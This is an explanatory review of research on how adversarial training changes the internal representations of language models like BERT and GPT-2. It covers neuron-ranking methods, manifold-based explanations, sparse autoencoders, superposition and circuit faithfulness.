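The word lists suggest that the neurons are related to past-tense verbs, despite their match rate of zero. Every word on the two adversarial lists is a verb form without a past-tense ending, such as "become", "exist" or "face". Neurons unrelated to tense would be unlikely to produce such consistent lists.

LCA's use of absolute weights could explain this, because a neuron with a large negative weight for a tag ranks high even if its highest values are on other words. A neuron with high values on present-tense verbs and low values on past-tense ones would have a match rate of zero for VBD, even if it separated the two tenses perfectly. This is an inference from the method and the word lists, since Altinisik and colleagues don't report the weights or mention their signs.

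The published version of the study (July 2023) adds that Altinisik and colleagues used the LCA implementation in NeuroX. This implementation ignores the signs of the weights, as the NeuroX code and documentation both show.

The toolkit's function for listing a neuron's top words ignores direction too. According to its source code, NeuroX gives each word $w$ the score

$$s(w)=\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i=1}^{n_w}\left|\frac{h_i-\bar h}{\sigma}\right|$$

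Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word occurs, $h_i$ is the neuron's value at each occurrence, and $\bar h$ and $\sigma$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over the whole text. The top words are therefore those whose values are furthest from average in either direction. Another version of the NeuroX code also selects top words this way. Altinisik and colleagues don't say whether they used this function, and they describe using only the highest values.

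The choice affects the match rate. Take two invented neurons, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on past-tense verbs | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Value on present-tense verbs | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Top words by highest value | Present tense | Present tense |
| Top words by distance from the mean | Past tense | Present tense |

Listing words by highest value gives both neurons a match rate of 0% for past-tense verbs. Listing them by distance from the mean gives 100% for neuron 1 and 0% for neuron 2, although the two neurons separate the tenses equally well. A small shift in a neuron's values during fine-tuning could therefore change its match rate from 100% to 0%.

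The NeuroX function also averages over all occurrences of a word, so a word that occurs once can reach the top of the list because of a single sentence. This may be why the rare word "Aktiebolaget", Swedish for a limited company, appears among the top words for adjectives in two of the models.

Researchers could easily correct for the sign by multiplying each neuron's values by −1 if its weight for the tag is negative, before listing the words. This might restore past-tense verbs in the adversarial models and increase PGD-AT's advantage. But standard BERT's low scores for modals and adjectives could also come from neurons with negative weights, and correcting those would reduce the advantage.

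Even with the right sign, a neuron's top words show only part of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest values account for only a very small share of its causal effect on a network, and that inputs with lower values are often very different from those at the top. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted combination of several concepts. If the same is true of BERT, a neuron's top ten words could all be adjectives even though it influences the tagger mainly through other words.

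### Ten neurons on their own

In a second test, Altinisik and colleagues trained a linear model on only the ten top-ranked neurons of each tagger. It scored 34.2% for standard BERT, 38.6% for LDS and 35.3% for PGD-AT. They call both adversarial models' scores "significantly higher", but report no significance test or repeated runs. PGD-AT's 1.1-point advantage over standard BERT could easily be variation between runs.

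LDS does best on this test, whereas PGD-AT has the best match rate. The results can differ because the tests measure different things. The ten-neuron score is probably accuracy over all words, in which case it depends mainly on common tags, including the nouns missing from the match rates.

A high score with ten neurons isn't good evidence that the neurons are specialised. If each neuron detected one tag, the ten would cover only ten of about 45 tags. A neuron that helps distinguish several common tags would raise the score more than one that responds only to comparative adjectives. LDS may therefore do better because its top neurons are less specialised, or because they happen to cover more common tags.

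The selection of the ten neurons may also be partly arbitrary. If Altinisik and colleagues took them from NeuroX's combined ranking, where up to 45 neurons can tie for first place, ordering the tied neurons differently could have changed the scores.

Fan and colleagues caution that a good score can also come from the classifier's training rather than the quality of the neurons. Altinisik and colleagues could have checked for this by training the same linear model on ten random neurons from each tagger. If random neurons from the LDS model also scored about four points higher than those from standard BERT, the information would be easier to read from the whole network, and there would be no sign that it had become concentrated in the top neurons.

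### From specialised neurons to better generalisation

In their abstract, Altinisik and colleagues attribute the improved generalisation of adversarially trained models to more specialised neurons. However, they measured generalisation in sentiment classifiers and examined neurons in part-of-speech taggers. They don't report the three taggers' accuracy, so we don't know whether adversarial training improved the taggers' generalisation.

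They switched tasks because sentiment makes a poor label for individual words, but that doesn't require separate models. Researchers can still probe a sentiment classifier for parts of speech, as Durrani and colleagues did after standard fine-tuning. The same procedure would have shown whether the sentiment classifiers that generalised better also had more specialised neurons. The taggers can't show this, because their training rewarded them for distinguishing parts of speech.

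The results for LDS don't fit the explanation well. LDS scored higher than standard BERT on both neuron tests, but its sentiment classifier, trained on Movie Reviews, was more than five points less accurate on Yelp than the standard one. If specialised neurons were enough to improve generalisation, LDS should have improved there as well.

Memorisation could also produce a high match rate, although Altinisik and colleagues argue that a high rate makes it unlikely that the neurons have just memorised the training data. A tagger that had only memorised that "indicates", "begins" and "adds" are VBZ verbs could have a neuron with high values on all three, and this neuron would have a perfect match rate. Using each word's most frequent tag in the training data makes the problem worse, because a neuron that follows that tag scores well even where the word has a different role. A better test would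 measure the match rate on words absent from the fine-tuning data, or in sentences where a familiar word has an unusual tag.

Finally, specialisation could accompany better generalisation without causing it. To test for a causal link, researchers would need to disrupt the specialised neurons in a sentiment classifier and check whether its advantage on unfamiliar reviews disappears.

### Perturbations on and off the data manifold

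Two years later, the same five researchers proposed a different explanation in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024). They examined why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images but often maintains or raises accuracy on clean text in models like BERT. Their explanation depends on where the shifted vectors end up, and their main argument doesn't involve specialised neurons.

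A layer of BERT produces vectors with 768 dimensions. According to the manifold conjecture, the vectors for real text lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. If a vector is shifted along this surface, it still resembles those of real text, so training on the shifted vector is rather like training on an extra example. If it is shifted away from the surface, it enters a region where the model has had no training and its behaviour is undefined. Earlier work had linked shifts along the manifold to better generalisation and shifts away from it to better robustness.

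The intrinsic dimension of a layer is the number of variables needed to describe its data manifold. To estimate it, Altinisik and colleagues measured the distance from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the second distance is $\mu$ times the first and the manifold has dimension $I$, the ratio follows the distribution

$$f(\mu\mid I)=I\,\mu^{-(I+1)}$$

In one dimension, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, a median ratio of 2. In ten dimensions, the median is only 1.07, because neighbours can lie at almost the same distance in many more directions. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high intrinsic dimension. Altinisik and colleagues divide the estimate by the number of dimensions in the layer to make different models comparable.

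They used a separate measure for adversarial shifts. At each layer, they found the $k$ directions along which ordinary data vary most, stored them as the columns of a matrix $U^k$, and calculated the part of a vector $h$ that these directions can't reproduce:

$$e(h)=h-U^k(U^k)^{\top}h$$

Suppose ordinary vectors in a two-dimensional layer all lie on the horizontal axis. Moving one by (0.1, 0) leaves its error at zero, so it stays on the manifold. Moving it by (0, 0.1) gives an error of length 0.1. An adversarial example counts as off the manifold if its error exceeds a chosen threshold. The measure assumes a flat manifold, so it can be wrong about shifts where the real surface is curved. It also depends on the length of the shift, because a small enough shift from a typical vector stays below the threshold in any direction.

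Altinisik and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on AG News, IMDB and Yelp. In both models, the intrinsic dimension was high in the first layers and fell towards the last, while the error of the adversarial examples rose. Three image classifiers showed the opposite trend, as did LLaMA-2-7b, Vicuna and Mistral-7b, which are decoders, transformers that generate text one word at a time.

Standard adversarial training shifts the vectors at the first layer. In BERT, many of these shifts should stay on the manifold, which would explain why generalisation improves and robustness increases only a little. In image models, more of the shifts should leave the manifold, which would make the models more robust but less accurate. This explanation also suggests that results from BERT may not apply to decoders such as GPT-2.

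### Evidence from training at the last layer

If off-manifold shifts improve robustness, BERT should become more robust when the shifts occur at its last layer instead of its first. Altinisik and colleagues turned this idea into a method called SMAAT, short for Scalable Manifold Aware Adversarial Training. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of every layer, picks the layer with the lowest value, and runs projected gradient descent on the vectors there:

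$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{\text{above}}(f_{\text{below}}(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_{\text{below}}$ stands for the layers up to the chosen one and $f_{\text{above}}$ for the rest of the network. In BERT and RoBERTa, the chosen layer was always the last. SMAAT shifts the vector representing the whole text just before the classifier, freezes the layers below, and trains only what comes after. The attack therefore doesn't need gradients through the whole network, and SMAAT takes only 25 to 33% of the computing time of standard adversarial training.

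Altinisik and colleagues compared it with FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB from Li and colleagues that shifts the vectors at the first layer. The table shows accuracy on clean text and the average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks:

| Model and dataset | Clean: standard | Clean: FreeLB++ | Clean: SMAAT | Attacked: standard | Attacked: FreeLB++ | Attacked: SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
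| BERT, AG News | 94.5 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 34.2 | 47.1 | 73.5 |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| BERT, Yelp | 97.0 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.7 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 30.5 | 55.8 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 3.8 | 18.1 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.9 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 15.7 | 39.9 | 82.6 |

SMAAT is far more robust than FreeLB++ in every row, as the manifold explanation predicts. In another experiment, Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on Yelp with shifts at eight depths, from the embeddings to layer 12. Accuracy under a TextFooler attack rose as the shifts moved to higher layers.

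The evidence on generalisation is more mixed. FreeLB++ has the best clean accuracy on AG News and IMDB, but on Yelp it is about one point worse than standard training for both models. In a filter for harmful prompts, it raised BERT's clean accuracy on one dataset from 95.4% to 98.6%. In a search model, it raised the score for finding relevant passages among the top ten results from 36.4 to 39.6. Both gains are larger than those on AG News and IMDB.

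The experiment with eight depths gives less support to the idea that on-manifold shifts improve generalisation. If this is right, clean accuracy should have declined as the shifts moved to higher layers, but it stayed about the same. However, the experiment used Yelp, the one dataset in the table where training at the first layer didn't help, so there was little benefit to lose. Repeating it on IMDB would be a better test.

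FreeLB++ and SMAAT differ in the location of the shifts and also in how much of the model they update. FreeLB++ updates all of it, while SMAAT leaves most of it frozen, which could account for some of the difference in clean accuracy.

SMAAT freezes the encoder, so the trained model produces exactly the same word vectors as the original model, and LCA would give both the same neuron ranking and match rates. Yet SMAAT raises BERT's accuracy under attack on Yelp from 8.0% to 75.9%. A classifier can therefore become much more robust to these attacks without any change in the linguistic properties its neurons encode. SMAAT hardly changed clean accuracy, so this result doesn't count against specialised neurons as an explanation of generalisation.

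The two explanations are compatible, since training on realistic shifts might improve generalisation by making neurons more specialised. To test this, researchers could train sentiment classifiers with on-manifold and off-manifold shifts of equal length at the first layer, using several seeds for each, and then measure both clean accuracy and part-of-speech match rates, corrected for sign, in each model.

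## Sparse features and circuits after adversarial training

Altinisik and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a single part of speech. Single neurons may be the wrong unit to study, because a linguistic property can correspond to a direction in a model's vector space that spans many neurons. In a September 2026 study of GPT-2 Small, Elimadi compared standard and adversarially trained models by these directions and by the internal connections each model uses for a task.

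### More features than dimensions

Researchers call anything that a network represents as a direction a feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write a layer's vector as a sum of features:

$$h=\sum_i a_i f_i+b$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. In $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in very small networks, a network can store many more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once.

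Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 1.0 | 0 |
| Plural | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Question | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When only "past tense" is active, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot product with each direction is 1 for past tense and −0.5 for the other two, and setting the negative values to zero gives the right answer. When "past tense" and "plural" are both active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference.

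Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so it looks unspecialised even though each feature has its own direction. A linear probe can still find these directions because it combines neurons. But when LCA ranks neurons one by one, it splits each direction into separate weights, and the same neuron can rank highly for unrelated properties.

A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. Two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles, so they fit into two neurons without interference, but each feature changes both neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists such rotations among the other causes of polysemanticity. A model with less superposition therefore doesn't necessarily have more specialised neurons.

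### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for these directions without using labels. It is a small network that rewrites a vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad h'=\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each dictionary entry $d_i$ is a candidate feature, and $z_i$ is its activation. In the basic version, which Bereska and colleagues use, training minimises

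$$\lVert h-h'\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty, like the one in LCA, which here keeps most activations at zero. SAEs also work on large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first online in 2024) describes SAEs with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features corresponded to famous people or to sarcasm, and changing the activations of others, such as those for deception, changed the model's output.

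*The Ball and the Box* (2026) repeats a recent survey's warning that accurate reconstruction alone doesn't show that an SAE's features are the ones the network uses. Elimadi also cites evidence that two SAEs trained on the same data can learn quite different dictionaries. Counts of SAE features are therefore more useful for comparing models under identical settings than as absolute numbers.

### Fewer active features in GPT-2 Small

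Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the vectors entering block 8 of GPT-2 Small's 12. Each SAE had 12,288 features, 16 for every dimension of the vector, and an average of 32 were active per token. Elimadi mainly compared the standard model with the most robust adversarially trained one.

The main task was indirect object identification (IOI), which requires completing a sentence with the recipient's name. Both models do this almost perfectly.

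| Measure | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction error | 1.160 | 1.129 |
| The same, with vectors scaled to equal length | 0.0877 | 0.0768 |
| Features active on the IOI prompts | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features that account for 90% of the attribution | 343 | 276 |

The SAE reconstructed the adversarial model's vectors with 2.65% less error, a difference well outside the variation between SAEs trained with three different seeds. Shorter vectors would give smaller errors, but length doesn't explain the difference, because scaling all vectors to the same length increased it to about 12%.

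Elimadi counted a feature as active if it had a nonzero activation at a name or at the last word of any prompt. The adversarial model had 26% fewer active features than the standard model. Attribution estimates how much each feature contributes to the choice of name by multiplying the gradient of the model's score by the change in the feature's activation when the names are swapped. Fewer features accounted for 90% of the total attribution in the adversarial model, but they made up 23% of its active features, compared with 21% for the standard model, so its attribution was no more concentrated.

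In an experiment that comes closer to testing specialisation, Elimadi set each of the 100 features with the most attribution to zero and measured how much the model's whole next-word distribution changed. A feature specialised in choosing the name should have little other effect. The average change was smaller in the adversarial model for two of the three SAE seeds but larger for the third, so the experiment doesn't show that its features were more specialised.

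### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that is enough to perform a task. Elimadi treated GPT-2 Small as a graph with 156 nodes (144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks) and 32,491 edges, which carry the output of one node to another. To test a circuit, the procedure keeps the circuit's edges at their normal values and gives every other edge its value from a prompt with the names swapped. The faithfulness of a circuit with $k$ edges is

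$$F(k)=\frac{Y_k-Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{normal}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

where $Y$ is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Suppose $Y$ is 4 on the normal prompt and −4 on the swapped one. A circuit that gives 2.8 then has a faithfulness of 6.8 / 8 = 85%. At 50%, $Y$ would be zero and the circuit would favour neither name.

Nobody can test every possible set of edges, so Elimadi ranked them with a method called EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much each edge affects $Y$. These are the results for circuits made of the top-ranked edges:

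| Edges kept | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

Both models first reach 85% faithfulness with 1,000 edges. The adversarial model also reaches 90% with 1,000 edges, while the standard model needs 4,000. To reach 95%, the adversarial model needs 2,000 edges and the standard model needs 16,000, nearly half the network. With fewer than 1,000 edges, the standard model is usually ahead, but Elimadi doesn't count such incomplete sets as faithful circuits.

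The large differences in edge count come from small differences in faithfulness. At 1,000 edges the models are four points apart, but the standard model's curve is so flat beyond that that it needs thousands more edges to make up the difference. The adversarial model's curve also drops back to 92% at 4,000 edges. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the adversarial model would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

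Elimadi measured circuits on one set of 200 prompts and didn't test how much the results vary between sets. The SAE and circuit comparisons also leave out the original GPT-2 Small, so we can't tell whether adversarial training made the circuit smaller or standard training made it larger. Testing the original should be possible, since *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) used EAP-IG to find faithful circuits in models before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

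### Training strength, a second corpus and a weaker skill

Elimadi repeated the comparison for six adversarial models, varying the limit on the perturbation and the weight of the adversarial loss. The table orders the models from least to most robust. The SAE errors differ slightly from those above because this comparison used a fixed activation threshold.

| Limit on shift | Adversarial share of loss | Loss increase under attack | SAE error | Active features | Edges for 90% | Edges for 95% | Greater-than score |
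|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 0% | 1.642 | 1.153 | 1,601 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.671 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.655 | 1.132 | 1,483 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.609 |
| 7.5% | 20% | 0.556 | 1.128 | 1,408 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.584 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.495 | 1.124 | 1,371 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.554 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.494 | 1.143 | 1,370 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.559 |
| 7.5% | 50% | 0.413 | 1.130 | 1,266 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.500 |
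| 10% | 50% | 0.362 | 1.126 | 1,182 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.442 |

The number of active features falls steadily as robustness increases. SAE error is lower in every adversarial model than in the standard one, but it doesn't follow robustness as closely. At each limit on the shift, raising the adversarial share from 20% to 50% made the model more robust but slightly increased the error. Two of these error increases are small enough to be variation between SAE seeds, but the one at the 5% limit is too large.

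Every adversarial model also had a smaller circuit than the standard model at 90% and 95% faithfulness. This makes it less likely that the main result is an accident of one adversarial model. However, all six comparisons use the same standard model, so an unusually flat curve for that model would affect all of them.

Another pair of models, trained on the web corpus FineWeb instead of OpenWebText, provides some further support for these findings. The new standard model again needed 4,000 edges for 90% faithfulness, but only 8,000 for 95%. The new adversarial model needed 1,000 and 2,000, respectively. It also had fewer active features (1,126 compared with 1,549) and a slightly lower SAE error (1.077 compared with 1.089).

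The last column of the table shows scores on the greater-than task, in which the model has to give a later year than the one in the prompt. The score is the probability the model assigns to later years minus the probability it assigns to the others. The original GPT-2 Small scored 0.706, so standard training weakened this skill slightly, while adversarial training weakened it more with almost every increase in robustness.

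The most robust model also had fewer active features on the greater-than prompts (360 compared with 563). Its circuit reached 95% faithfulness with 2,000 edges, compared with 8,000, but both models reached 90% with 256 edges. Elimadi doesn't treat this task as a test of the main claim, because the models aren't equally good at it.

### Superposition and vulnerability to attack

The explanations for these changes come from toy models and image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them. If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.2 with a target feature, raising each one by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the target were fully active. Adversarial training should then favour networks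 with less overlap between features.

In toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, making the features rarer increased superposition and left the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already reported that vulnerability rises with superposition, but expressed uncertainty about how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

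In ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly. SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of standard ones, as in GPT-2 Small. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of reduced superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

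In Elimadi's adversarial GPT-2 models, the vectors' variation was more concentrated in a few directions, and the concentration increased with each step up in robustness. This concentration may make the vectors easier to reconstruct, however many features they contain. But having fewer features could itself cause the concentration, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### Dropped features or purified ones

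In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features, which help on ordinary data but can be disrupted by a small perturbation. With fewer features to store, the models would need less superposition.

Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, multiplying the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

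The design makes this result almost inevitable. The attack could shift an input by 10% of the average input length. At the highest sparsity, this is about 1 by a rough calculation, while a weak feature's value is never above 0.2. The attack could therefore erase or imitate any weak feature, and the network lost very little accuracy by ignoring all of them. Elimadi acknowledges that the design only approximates non-robust features in real classifiers. The four sparsity levels also come from a range chosen because the adversarial network consistently dropped more features there.

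In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) reach the conflicting conclusion that adversarial training purifies a small part of each existing feature, rather than removing non-robust features or learning new robust ones. They prove this for two-layer networks on a particular kind of artificial data, and report supporting experiments on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

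In their account, standard training gives each neuron a large weight on its main feature and tiny weights on many others. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its main feature and 0.03 on each of 400 others. If an ordinary input activates five of those other features at a value of 1, they add only 0.15 to the neuron's value. An attacker who shifts all 400 by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.6. Adversarial training removes the tiny weights but keeps the main feature, which makes the neuron harder to disturb.

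This happens even when all the features are at right angles, so a network can be vulnerable without superposition. Allen-Zhu and Li began adversarial training from a trained network, whereas the toy networks learned their features during adversarial training. Researchers who fine-tune BERT or continue training GPT-2 also start from trained models, so purification is the closer comparison in this respect.

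The two accounts predict different results for linguistic neurons. If adversarial training drops features, some properties should become harder for any probe to find. If it purifies them, the same neurons should keep their main property and respond less to others, which would fit the claim by Altinisik and colleagues. Using probes, Ebrahimi and colleagues found more syntax in the adversarial models than in the standard ones, so adversarial fine-tuning doesn't seem to drop at least the grammatical features from BERT.

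### When the number of features grows

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They measure the share $p_i$ of total SAE activation that belongs to each feature and calculate the number of effective features as

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

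Bereska and colleagues tested image classifiers of different sizes on datasets of digits, clothing and small photographs. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to 100% on tasks with two classes, but often reduced it, by up to 60%, on tasks with ten. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. The researchers conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one already at its limit has to drop some.

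Predicting the next word is demanding for a network as small as GPT-2 Small, so the fall in active features fits this pattern. But BERT is large for a two-class task like sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. If the pattern holds for text, adversarial training should have increased the number of features in the sentiment classifiers of Altinisik and colleagues. Nobody has tested this, and Bereska and colleagues describe exceptions they can't explain even among image classifiers.

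### What the GPT-2 results imply for linguistic neurons

Fewer active features and better reconstruction are consistent with the idea that adversarial training makes a model's encoding cleaner. But Elimadi didn't test any part-of-speech or syntax labels, so we don't know whether any of the changed features were grammatical. Indirect object identification depends partly on who does what in a sentence, but a model can do it by finding the name that occurs only once.

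The results also concern directions rather than neurons. A direction for past-tense verbs could become easier for an SAE to find while still spanning hundreds of neurons, so LCA's match rates might not improve. GPT-2 is also a decoder, and in the later work by Altinisik and colleagues, adversarial shifts behaved differently in decoders than in BERT.

The evidence comes from a single-author preprint on a 124-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. Elimadi describes the work as the first comparison of its kind for language models, and no similar analysis of a larger adversarially trained model seems to exist. The closest is *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), which compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, including one trained with perturbations to its intermediate layers. However, it examines how the models represent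 refusing a request, not grammar.

Elimadi plans to release the trained models and SAEs, which would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could run tagged text through the original, standard and adversarial versions of GPT-2 Small and measure how well the best single neuron and the best single SAE feature predict each tag. If adversarial training improved prediction only for the SAE features, the model would encode the tags more cleanly, but its neurons would not be more specialised.
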